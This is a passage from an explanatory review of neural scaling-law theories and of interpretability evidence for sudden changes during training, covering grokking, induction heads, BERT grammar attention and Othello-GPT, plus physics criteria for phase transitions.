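A single exponent could match by luck, so the researchers also tested a more detailed prediction. For each n, they plotted the loss on tokens with exactly n tokens of context against the amount of training data. These n-gram curves looked quite different, but the theory predicts that dividing the amount of data by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ will make them coincide. The rescaled curves did coincide, and for most models the match visibly worsened when the researchers used values of β outside the measured range.

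The exception was a LLaMA-style network trained on TinyStories, whose curves matched best with a β of about 0.65. With that value, the formula gives an exponent of 0.25, but the network's overall exponent was still compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this.

The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to use the context within its reach. If the model learned this slowly, the speed of that learning would set the exponent. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the researchers found that the loss approached its floor faster than the predicted exponent implies, as the theory requires. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods.

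### How independent the prediction is

Cagnetta and colleagues calculated β by counting pairs of tokens. There are far too many possible contexts to calculate γ that way, so they estimated it from the losses of trained networks at each context length. The prediction therefore depends partly on the same kind of network whose learning it is supposed to explain. Networks of several designs, including some that aren't transformers, gave consistent curves, which is good evidence that γ mostly reflects the text.

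It is less clear whether a single γ describes text at all distances. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) tests a different theory against the fall in next-token entropy in several families of language models. Most fits were excellent, but in the Qwen and Llama models the entropy at first fell faster than a power law. In Cagnetta's experiments, the useful distance reached only a few tens of tokens, while current models can read more than 100,000.

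More seriously, *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) points out that Cagnetta and colleagues ignored irreducible loss when analysing their data. They fitted straight lines on logarithmic axes to both the total loss and the entropy, which makes both exponents too small if the irreducible loss is well above zero. The agreement could hold anyway. If the loss equals the entropy at distance n*, the slope of the loss curve is the slope of the entropy curve divided by 2β, whatever the irreducible loss, as long as both fits cover the same distances. But the values of 0.14 and 0.19 would still be too low to compare with exponents from fits that include the irreducible loss.

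### Storing more features than dimensions

Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore at MIT have worked on the main alternative with several colleagues. Part of it concerns a network's width, which is how many numbers, or dimensions, it uses internally to represent each token. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) starts from the observation that a language model represents far more words and concepts than it has dimensions. It can do this by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

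The overlaps cause errors because activating one feature slightly activates others. With ν directions in m dimensions, the largest squared overlap is at least (ν − m)/(m(ν − 1)), which is close to 1/m when ν is much larger than m. For 50,000 features, this bound is about 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00048 in 2,000. If the loss is proportional to the squared overlaps, doubling the width roughly halves the loss.

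They tested this on a small network that compresses and reconstructs lists of up to 10,240 features. By adjusting a training setting called weight decay, they could make the network store either only the most common features or nearly all of them. When it stored only the most common ones, the loss was the total frequency of the missing features, much as in Michaud's theory, and followed a power law only if the frequencies did. When it stored nearly all of them, the loss fell roughly as 1/width for three very different frequency distributions, only one of which was a power law.

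This is a good experiment because it changes the data separately from the way the network stores them. It also shows that both kinds of theory can be right, for different networks. The 1/width law still depends somewhat on the data, since the exponent rose above 1 when a few features were much more common than the rest.

Four families of open language models showed strong superposition and a loss that fell roughly as 1/width. But other theories can also match how loss changes with width on real text. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) analysed a much simpler model that predicts each token from the one before it and represents tokens as random vectors of limited width. Its scaling with width depends on the power law for word frequencies, and its predictions closely matched experiments on two collections of real text.

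### Why the exponent might be one-third

The other main part of the theory concerns training time. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a power law from the softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. To give one token nearly all the probability, the network has to score that token much higher than the others.

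Suppose the network already ranks the tokens correctly and only has to increase the spread of the scores, s. A moderate spread is enough for most contexts. The remaining loss comes mainly from contexts where the top two scores are nearly tied, and doubling s halves the range of near-ties that still cause trouble. The loss is therefore proportional to 1/s, and its slope to 1/s². Training changes s at a rate proportional to the slope, so

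ds/dt ∝ 1/s², which gives s ∝ t^(1/3) and L ∝ t^(−1/3).

The time t is the sum of the learning rates over all training steps. If a model sees each token once and the training settings stay comparable, t is roughly proportional to the amount of data, so this part of the loss depends on data with the same exponent as on t. Eight times as much data would halve this part of the loss.

The argument applies only if the correct probabilities are sharply peaked, and only while the network's scores are spread out, but much less than they need to be. Liu and colleagues trained a one-layer network to copy the probabilities of another. The loss fell roughly exponentially when those probabilities were flat, but followed a power law with an exponent near one-third when they were sharply peaked.

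One earlier explanation was that the power law in language models comes from the softmax that produces the final probabilities. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore later pointed to attention instead. An attention head uses a softmax to set how much weight each earlier token gets. In the Pythia models, the scores in some attention heads kept growing roughly as t^(1/3) late in training, while the scores for the final probabilities did not.

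To test this without the final softmax, they trained a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to match another model's raw scores. The final scores stopped spreading out, but the scores in some attention heads kept spreading, and the late part of the loss curve still had an exponent of about one-third. This is strong evidence against the original version of the explanation, at least as the only cause.

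### One formula with fixed exponents

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine these results with a third one about depth, the number of layers ℓ. If the layers make similar small corrections with independent errors, averaging over them makes the loss fall as 1/ℓ. The combined formula is

L = L₀ + c₁/t^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ,

where L₀ is the irreducible loss. Liu and Gore argue that the data and the details of the design change the coefficients but not the exponents.

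A model of width m and depth ℓ has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters. If width and depth grow together, N grows as m³, and the formula implies that the reducible loss falls as N^(−1/3). If the exponent for data is the same, the best way to use more computation is to increase model size and data in equal proportion, as in the Chinchilla work. The reducible loss then falls as computation to the power −1/6, so halving it takes 64 times as much computation.

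Liu and Gore fitted the formula to three sets of runs after leaving out some of the data. They then let the exponents vary to see what values the remaining data would give.

| Runs | Data left out | Exponents when free |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | The first one or two checkpoints of each model, and the two smallest of eight models when fitting width and depth | Time: 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | 10 of 245 runs, those with the least data | Data: 0.34 ± 0.01; width: 0.87 ± 0.06; depth: 0.97 ± 0.20 |
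| Farseer | 80 of 404 runs, those with the highest loss | Data: 0.349 ± 0.009; model size: 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The exponents for time and data are close to one-third across models that different teams trained on different text. The predicted exponents for width and depth have much less support. The Pythia fit uses six models to estimate three numbers, and width and depth always grow in proportion in Farseer's models, so nobody can separate their effects there. The exponents for width in Chinchilla and model size in Farseer are also two or three standard errors below the predicted values.

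Liu and Gore had a reason to exclude some runs, since the formula is meant for large, well-trained models. But for Chinchilla and Farseer, they chose how many to drop by minimising the average uncertainty of the fitted coefficients, which favours the range where the assumed exponents fit best. They dropped a fifth of the Farseer runs, which is a lot, and it would be useful to see how the free exponents change with the cut-off.

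The formula also treats each source of loss as separate. According to *Skaling*, formulas that add a term for model size to a term for data make systematic errors when models have very little or very much data for their size, because the two factors interact. Liu and Gore expect such interactions to be small in large, well-trained models.

### Random walks without power laws

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether scaling laws need power laws in the data. They generated a random graph with about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 links, and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next step of a walker that chose among the links at its current node with equal probability. Neither the graph nor the walk contained a power law. Each node had roughly the same number of neighbours, and the influence of earlier steps decayed exponentially.

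The transformers still showed scaling laws, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. For model size, the power law's mean squared error was about a seventh of the best exponential curve's (1.07 × 10⁻⁸ against 7.03 × 10⁻⁸). For data, it was about a 24th (8.86 × 10⁻⁸ against 2.13 × 10⁻⁶), a smaller advantage than the 50 to 100 times the researchers generally report. The exponential was again the only rival curve they tried.

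Ordinary sampling error can produce a power law in the amount of data here, even if the data has no special structure. Someone could learn the walk by counting how often each step occurs. The error in each estimated probability would fall as D^(−1/2), and the extra loss depends on the square of that error, so it would fall as 1/D, a power law with an exponent of 1. The transformers' slower improvement still needs explaining.

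The results were similar on a graph grown by preferential attachment, whose degrees do follow a power law, though the fit for model size was somewhat worse. These experiments show that scaling laws don't always require power laws in the data. They don't refute Cagnetta's theory, because natural text could have a scaling law for a different reason than a random walk does.

The random graph result is hard to interpret as evidence about the one-third law. The walker can reach only about 13 of the 8,000 nodes in one step, so most probabilities should be zero, but none of the 13 is much more likely than the others. If this counts as a peaked distribution, the exponent of 0.75 is evidence against the law. Otherwise, the derivation doesn't apply.

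### Simplifying language step by step

Barkeshli and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on increasingly simple versions of language. The intermediate versions were text generated by transformers with one or two layers, and the simplest was text generated by a bigram model, which chooses each token using only the one before it.

| Training data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
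|---|---|---|
| Bigram text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Natural text | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

As the text became simpler, the exponent for model size roughly doubled, while the one for data stayed near 0.5. Most of that increase came at the last step, between text from a one-layer transformer and bigram text.

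The steady exponent for data is hard to explain with Cagnetta's theory. In bigram text, tokens before the last one provide no extra information about the next token, so a model can't improve by looking further back, which is the mechanism the theory proposes. Yet the exponent hardly changes. A defender could reply that the transformers in these experiments saw only 50 tokens of context and that a different mechanism takes over in bigram text. But it would then be a coincidence that the two mechanisms give such similar exponents.

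Liu and Gore would expect a steady exponent, but of one-third rather than a half. These networks were small and shallow, so they may not have reached the range where the formula applies.

The exponent for model size differs between bigram text and natural text, which counts against a fixed law for width. In another set of runs on natural text, Barkeshli and colleagues used two-layer networks with widths from 64 to 2,048 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Most of the parameters in such networks are embeddings, so the number of parameters grows roughly in proportion to width over most of this range. A loss that falls as 1/width should therefore give an exponent not far below 1. The exponent in these runs was only 0.35, compared with about 1 for bigram text.

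The same comparison counts against theories in which the data alone determine the exponent. The exponent of 0.35 came from networks that used the standard method of setting initial weights and learning rates. With a different method, designed to keep learning stable as width increases, natural text gave an exponent of about 0.5. The two sets of runs also differed in context length and batch size, so the method may not be the only cause. But both the data and training choices seem able to change the exponent.

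### Where the theories disagree

Cagnetta's exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 and the one-third law lead to very different forecasts of how much data it takes to halve the reducible loss. An exponent of one-third requires eight times as much data, 0.185 about 42 times as much, and 0.141 about 136 times.

Liu and Gore suggest that each theory may be right for a different stage of training. Early on, a model's probabilities are fairly flat, the softmax behaves almost like a linear function, and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the probabilities become peaked and the one-third law applies. This is plausible and testable. If it is right, the exponent should change during a single run at about the time the attention scores begin their steady growth.

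But the numbers might differ for two simpler reasons. The first is that Liu and Gore include the irreducible loss, while Cagnetta and colleagues leave it out. A fair comparison would fit both sets of runs in the same way. With a β of 0.9, the formula γ/(2β) gives one-third only if γ is 0.6, about twice the measured value. Barkeshli's work suggests that leaving out the irreducible loss can produce an error of that size.

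The second is that the theories concern different limits. Cagnetta and colleagues made sure that only the amount of text limited their models, while the one-third law describes how loss falls with the number of training steps. In a single pass through the data, the amount of text and the number of steps grow together. Liu and Gore conclude that training is limited by steps rather than data, so training on the same text again could keep lowering the loss. On Cagnetta's theory, repetition can't reveal patterns that are too faint to detect in the text.

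Researchers could separate these effects by varying the number of distinct tokens and the number of training steps independently. If the loss depends mainly on the number of steps unless the dataset is very small, that would support Liu and Gore's explanation. If the loss levels off at a floor that falls as D^(−γ/(2β)), that would support Cagnetta's. Both explanations could also be right, in which case the tighter limit would determine the loss.

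### Changing the data while keeping the loss function

Researchers could directly test whether data determine the exponent by changing the statistics of the text while keeping the network and the loss function the same. They can already generate artificial text in which γ and β vary independently. Under Cagnetta's theory, lowering β from 1.0 to 0.5 with γ fixed at 0.3 should double the exponent from 0.15 to 0.30. Under the one-third law, the same change should affect only the coefficient, provided the next-token probabilities remain sharply peaked. Researchers would have to check that they do, because changing the correlations could also make the text harder to predict.

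In 2022, Ben Sorscher and colleagues tried an early intervention of this general kind by pruning data, which means removing less useful examples before training. According to Cagnetta and colleagues, Sorscher's team showed that pruning can produce better than power-law scaling, both in theory and in practice. If so, the usual power law isn't an unavoidable result of how networks learn. But pruning changes many properties of a dataset at once, so we can't tell from this result which of them matters.

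*Do Quantum Models Scale Like LLMs?* (2026) describes a more controlled change in training data. The researchers took the data from a quantum system that they could tune towards or away from its critical point, where correlations extend over many distances. The Chinchilla formula fitted well near the critical point but not in general. The researchers suggest that scaling laws appear most clearly when patterns in the data are spread over many scales. This supports the view that data affect whether there is a stable power law at all. It is consistent with the random-graph result, because power laws in the data could make a scaling law more likely without being necessary for one.

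### Changing the network while keeping the data

The reverse test is to keep the text the same and change the part of the network that supposedly causes the power law. The experiment that bypassed the final softmax did this, but its result fits both theories. The exponent stayed near one-third, as the attention explanation predicts. It would also have stayed the same if the data determined it, because the text hadn't changed.

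Liu and colleagues have since proved that, under mild conditions, the one-third law holds for almost any reasonable loss function. This makes their theory more general, but changing the loss function is no longer a good way to test it. A better test would replace the softmax inside attention with a function that can put all its weight on one token without ever-larger scores. If attention is the bottleneck, and the final softmax isn't another one, the loss should fall faster than t^(−1/3). If it still falls at the same rate on the same text, the explanation is probably wrong.

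## Intervening on training and inspecting the network

Researchers have made more progress explaining sudden improvements within a single training run than explaining neural scaling laws, because many of these improvements also occur in networks small enough to train repeatedly. To find the cause of an improvement, they can change something during training and see whether the performance curve changes, or they can identify the structure inside the network that produces the behaviour and show that removing it removes the behaviour. Removing part of a network is called ablation, and it usually means setting that part's output to zero and measuring how much worse the network performs.

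Ablation can understate or overstate a part's importance. If two parts do the same job, removing either one changes little, so both look useless. If other parts depend on a structure, removing it may severely impair the network even though the structure contributes nothing to the behaviour. A change made during training lets the network find a substitute, but it usually affects more than its target, which breaks Woodward's rule that an intervention should affect the outcome only through the factor being tested. A structure can also grow at the same time as an ability without contributing to it.

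### Grokking on modular addition

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues described grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, starts to get unseen examples right. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 30 gives 17. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and soon got all of these right, but it failed on the others until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the data), when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. The loss on unseen sums also fell suddenly, so a harsh scoring rule can't explain the jump.

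The network adds by rotating points around a circle. It represents the number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and combines it with b using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

and the matching one for sines. It then gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. With a single frequency, the closest wrong answers would get 0.998 of the top score. The network adds the scores from five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), whose near misses fall on different numbers, so only the right answer does well on all five.

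Nanda and colleagues found this structure in the weights and then tested it. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, but removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the five reduced the loss by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with simple formulas of the kind the algorithm requires, and the loss rose by only 3%. Replacement is a harder test than removal, because a wrong account of what the neurons compute would probably have made the network fail.

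Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present in earlier saved copies of the network. They calculated a "restricted loss", using only the five frequencies, and an "excluded loss", using the training data with those frequencies removed from the network's output. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training data and the restricted loss stayed high. From 1,400 to 9,400, the restricted loss fell and the excluded loss rose, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. So the network was gradually switching to the circular algorithm. The test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost what it had memorised.

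The switch depends on weight decay, which penalises large parameters. With less of it, grokking took much longer, and without it or some similar penalty, these networks never grokked. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. Their account predicted "ungrokking", in which a network goes back to memorising when trained further on too little data, and "semi-grokking", in which it generalises only partly. They then found both, which is stronger evidence for their account than explaining an already known curve. Another team induced or eliminated grokking by controlling the size of the starting parameters.

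The two progress measures are seriously limited because researchers need to know the finished algorithm to define them. Nanda and colleagues could trace the lead-up to the jump afterwards, but they had no general way to predict when it would happen.

### Progress under flat and smooth curves

Naidu, Wang and colleagues (*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, 2025) found similar hidden progress without memorisation. They trained transformers on ten tasks, such as binary addition and searching a graph, without repeating training examples. On six of the tasks, the loss barely improved over a wide range of computation and then fell quickly. The researchers used linear probes, simple formulas fitted to read a quantity from a network's internal activity. During the slow phase, the probes could already read some of the quantities a standard algorithm would use, such as the carry bit in addition.

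Naidu and colleagues call these quantities "quiet features". To test whether the networks used these features, they erased the direction each probe read and compared the drop in performance with the drop from erasing a random direction.

| Task | Feature erased | Loss before | Loss after | Loss after random erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.03 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
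| Addition, 16 bits | Next bit of the first number | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Addition, 32 bits | Next bit of the first number | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.79 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Breadth-first search | Queue of points to visit | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.005 |

The null result in the second row is hard to interpret because the 16-bit network may have had a second copy of the information, or may never have used the feature that the probe could read. The addition networks had almost no loss before the erasure, so they had already passed the sudden drop. The experiment therefore establishes that the finished networks used most of these features, but not that the features' early growth caused the drop. Many quiet features became harder to read afterwards, perhaps because the networks had switched to other representations.

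A smooth loss curve can also hide sudden changes. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025), Sara Kangaslahti and colleagues broke down changes in loss by direction in parameter space and grouped examples whose loss changed in similar ways. Loss dropped abruptly for some groups while the average fell smoothly. Michaud's theory of discrete skills would predict this, but the grouping alone doesn't identify which parts of the network are responsible.

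### Induction heads and in-context learning

The most studied sudden change in language models concerns in-context learning, which means using earlier text in the prompt to predict later text, without changing any parameters. One structure that does this is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely. If "Mrs Dursley" appears earlier in the prompt, a model with induction heads is more likely to continue the next "Mrs" with "Dursley". The induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that records the previous token at each position.

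Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token than on the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads appeared in the same period. One-layer transformers can't form the two-step circuit that induction heads require, and they developed little in-context learning.

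The coincidence is striking, but a third change could have produced both. Olsson and colleagues suggest, for example, that the networks might have been learning to combine layers in general. To test the connection, they changed the design. An attention head decides where to look by comparing the current token with a "key" for each earlier token. They let each head blend the key at position j with the one before it:

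new key_j = s·key_j + (1 − s)·key_(j−1),

where the head learns s, a number between 0 and 1. This makes induction possible in a single layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before. This moved both the heads and the ability, as the hypothesis predicts, although the change would also help any other mechanism that needs to know the previous token.

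In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, but Olsson and colleagues did not run this test on their largest models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing every induction head from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their performance on artificial sequences to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters performed much worse than before but still above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

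But copying also depends on parts other than induction heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compares removing the strongest induction head with removing the MLP block in the same layer, which processes each token separately. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, removing the head reduced a copying score by 1.41, and removing the MLP block reduced it by 2.16. A behaviour can depend on many parts, so when removing a part damages the behaviour, researchers can't tell from the damage alone what that part does.

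### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied the redundancy problem in a two-layer transformer. Each prompt showed two drawn characters with their labels, then repeated one of the characters, and the network had to give that character's label. The labels changed from prompt to prompt, so the network couldn't memorise them. Its accuracy first stalled at 50%, when it was choosing between the two labels at random, and then rose to 99.99%.

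Several heads in the second layer had become induction heads. Removing the strongest one reduced accuracy by only about a percentage point, and removing any other had almost no effect. With the strongest head as the only one left in its layer, accuracy was still 98%. The strongest head and the others could therefore make up for each other's removal, so removing one head at a time could make them all seem unimportant. Networks trained with only one working head in the second layer all learned the task, but later, so the extra heads mainly speed up learning.

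To find out why the jump is sudden, Singh and colleagues clamped parts of the circuit, fixing their activity at the correct values from the start of training. As a simplified example, suppose the output is the product a·b·c, the target is 1, and all three factors start at 0.01. Training changes a at the rate (1 − abc)·bc, and b and c follow the same pattern, so each factor hardly moves while the other two are tiny. The product stays below 0.001 for the first 90 units of time, then passes 0.7 before the 100th. With b and c fixed at 1 from the start, the product passes 0.7 after about 1.2 units, with no plateau.

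The induction circuit seems to work similarly, with three parts that develop together: recording the previous token, matching the current token to an earlier one, and copying the label. The jump normally took about 200,000 training steps. When the researchers supplied the first part, it took about 75,000. When they supplied everything except copying, the plateau disappeared and the loss fell smoothly.

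This also explained why certain changes to the data delay the jump. Adding more kinds of character slowed matching but not copying, while adding more labels slowed copying but not matching. Ablating a fully trained network could not have revealed this, because all three parts are necessary by then.

### Changing what the model learns from

The training data also help determine whether in-context learning develops. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) varied the data in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. In-context learning appeared when items came in bursts and when there were many rare classes, and it was stronger when an item's meaning could change between contexts. When item frequencies followed a skewed distribution like that of words, a model could both learn from context and store facts in its parameters. The network's architecture mattered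 too, because the same data didn't produce in-context learning in recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time. Later work by Singh and others found that the ability can fade if training continues long enough.

Recent experiments have changed the training of much larger models. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters using a method they call HAPAX, which omits the loss on any token that an induction head could predict. These tokens made up about 32% of the text. They stayed in the input, but the models weren't trained to predict them. For a control model, the researchers omitted the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

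After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time and the control 93.5%, but the HAPAX model did so only 13.3% of the time. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads at some point became strong at finding earlier matches. In the HAPAX model, only one did, and it did so gradually.

The HAPAX model could still learn from examples when the answer wasn't in the prompt, such as when it had to name Egypt's capital after seeing two other countries paired with theirs. On 34 such tasks, it scored 19.5% on average, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. Some of the ordinary model's successes came from copying an answer that happened to appear in the examples. When the researchers prevented this, the ordinary model scored 15.1% and the HAPAX model 22.1%. The gap is partly due to the ordinary model copying wrong answers, so it doesn't necessarily mean that HAPAX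 models learn better from examples.

This weakens the broader reading of the 2022 result. The jump in Olsson's measure seems mostly to reflect copying, and other kinds of in-context learning can develop without copying. But HAPAX didn't eliminate copying entirely, so a little may still be necessary. The method also greatly increased the loss on ordinary text, which was 3.76 after 5,000 steps, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 2.70 for the control. The main results come from one seed, though two further runs and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

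In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) added short repeated sequences to the early training data. In models with 0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters, induction heads appeared in earlier layers than usual, but performance hardly changed. They then removed the strongest induction heads. In the smallest models, this reduced the score on in-context tasks by 22.6% after ordinary training but only 4.9% after training with the extra sequences. They conclude that making a mechanism more visible doesn't make the model depend on it. But the measurements are noisy: removing random heads *improved* the smallest ordinary model's score by 17%. At 1 billion parameters, the ordinary model had the stronger induction heads, so the extra sequences don't reliably produce more induction activity.

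Fewer induction heads form if another part of the network can copy easily. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with 1.7 billion parameters and a built-in copying component. On one test they had four induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and they copied better. Two models can therefore produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms.

A part's role can also change during training. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) follows heads that favour copying in OLMo-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Their direct contribution to the output peaked after 9 billion training tokens and had fallen by more than 85% after 336 billion. But silencing copying heads had as large an effect after 1,049 billion tokens as after 168 billion, so they still mattered despite their small direct contribution. In a model with 160 million parameters, *Copying Before Suppression*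 (2026) finds that copying heads have a reliable effect by step 1,800, but heads that suppress copying have no reliable effect until step 6,000. Ablating parts of the finished network may therefore reveal little about what caused a jump early in training.

### Attention to grammar in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) tested whether an internal structure is necessary for learning an ability. They studied BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. This specialisation appeared abruptly during a steep fall in the loss, and the score on a grammar test began to rise sharply soon afterwards.

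The researchers then changed the quantity that training minimises to

L = ordinary loss + λ·(attention between grammatically connected words).

A positive λ discourages this attention and a negative λ encourages it. They trained three networks for each setting and compared them after 100,000 steps. Guessing would score 0.50 on the grammar test.

| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Loss | Grammar score |
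|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 ± 0.02 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 ± 0.01 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 ± 0.03 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 ± 0.01 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for complex grammatical abilities. Their evidence is stronger than an ablation would provide, because the networks could have learned another solution over 100,000 training steps and still did worse. But 0.67 is well above guessing, so the networks still learned a good deal of grammar. The penalty also discourages BERT from using closely related words for any purpose, and some of the damage to its grammatical ability may come from worse prediction in general.

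Encouraging the structure didn't improve the grammar score, and across ordinary runs with different seeds, networks with more of it were no better at grammar. Perhaps a network needs only a certain amount. Suppressing the structure briefly helped slightly, though the advantage faded in longer runs. Suppressing it for too long prevented it from appearing properly later. The networks did worst when the researchers lifted the suppression penalty in the middle of another sudden change, which began at around step 6,000, so the timing of an intervention can matter as much as its target.

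Chen and colleagues also warn that a structure could be vestigial, like the human tailbone. A network might use it early in training and build other parts around it, then no longer need it for its original purpose. Ablating it would still do damage, which would make it look like the cause.

### A board inside Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a well-known test of whether a network uses an internal picture of the world. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The training data included no boards or rules, but the network learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. Probes could read the contents of each square from its internal activity with an error of about 2%.

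The researchers then altered that activity until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, and let the network continue. It mostly predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that board. This is good evidence that the network uses the representation. Li's team needed nonlinear probes, but in 2023 Neel Nanda and others found that linear ones work if they distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, rather than black from white.

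In 2024 another group, which included Adam Karvonen, argued that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics". They found neurons that seemed to follow narrow rules about particular moves and arrangements of discs, and suggested that the network works out the board from many such rules instead of one general procedure. This doesn't contradict Li's result, because a network could use a board representation built from narrow rules. But changing that representation can't settle how the network computes it. A better test would use rare positions that few of the rules cover, where a collection of rules should make more mistakes than usual and a general procedure should not.

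### Grading the evidence

These kinds of evidence form a rough scale, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A structure and an ability appear together | A candidate for the cause | Something else may produce both |
| Removing the structure removes the ability | The finished network depends on the structure | Backups can hide a cause, and general damage can imitate one |
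| Changing the structure during training changes the ability | The structure affects learning | The change may act in other ways too |
| The mechanism predicts when the change will occur in a new run | The account applies beyond the runs that suggested it | It may hold only in a simplified setting |

Few results are of the last kind. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) come closest in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. For a modified transformer and a very simple task, they prove that training stays within 19 dimensions of the parameter space, and they find that only three of these account for the appearance of an induction head. Within those three, the time until the head appears grows as the square of the context length. Doubling the length should therefore make it take about four times as long, a prediction anyone can make before training a new network and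 then test. Whether the rule holds for full language models is unknown.

Other work predicts whether a change in training will make the jump come earlier or later, but not when it will occur. Singh and colleagues' results imply that a larger set of labels should delay the jump by slowing the development of the copying part. According to Şahin and colleagues, Wang and Murfet (2026) went further and showed that giving some tokens more weight when training a 3-million-parameter language model could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads.

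A correct forecast isn't enough to establish a mechanism, since Kepler's rule also gave the right periods for planets he had never seen. The forecast has to follow from the proposed mechanism, and it should still hold after someone changes a factor that matters under that mechanism. Zhao and colleagues found that some runs succeed and others fail when only the seed differs, so the forecast should also include the likely variation in timing. For induction heads, a good test would be to write down the training step at which they are expected to form, with a range, for each of several new context lengths, and then train enough networks at each length to check the range.

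## Judging claims of phase transitions and critical points

Researchers often describe sudden changes in language models as phase transitions, and power laws in generated text as signs of a critical point. Both terms have strict meanings in physics, and a steep curve alone is not enough to pass the tests for either.

### What physicists require

A phase transition is an abrupt change in the collective state of many interacting parts. The control parameter is the quantity being varied, such as temperature. The order parameter shows which phase the system is in, as magnetisation does for iron.

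The standard example is the Ising model, a grid of spins that each point up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins tend to point the same way, and heat flips them at random. The order parameter is the average of all the spins. On a two-dimensional grid, most spins point the same way at temperatures below about 2.27 (in the usual units). Above that, the up and down spins cancel out.

Strictly speaking, only an infinite grid has a phase transition. A grid of n spins has 2ⁿ possible arrangements, and the probability of each changes smoothly with temperature, so every average does too. The change in magnetisation gets steeper as the grid grows, but a singularity (a jump, a kink or a divergence) appears only in the infinite limit.

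Nobody can measure an infinite grid, so physicists use finite-size scaling: they measure several finite grids and check whether the curves sharpen with size as theory predicts. In the two-dimensional Ising model, the fluctuations in magnetisation, multiplied by the number of spins, peak near the transition. Doubling the width of the grid makes this peak about 3.4 times as high and half as wide. If we rescale the axes to cancel these changes, the curves for all large grids should coincide near the transition.

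The correlation between two spins, meaning the average of their product, depends on distance in a different way in each phase.

| Temperature | State | Correlation as distance grows |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Ordered | Levels off at about 0.83 |
| 2.27 | Critical point | Falls as a power law, to 56% for each tenfold increase in distance |
| 3.0 | Disordered | Falls exponentially, roughly tenfold for every five squares |

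In the ordered phase, distant spins point the same way because both align with the majority. In the disordered phase, a spin's influence fades by a roughly constant factor with each step away from it. At the critical point, clusters of aligned spins occur at every size, so there is no typical distance.

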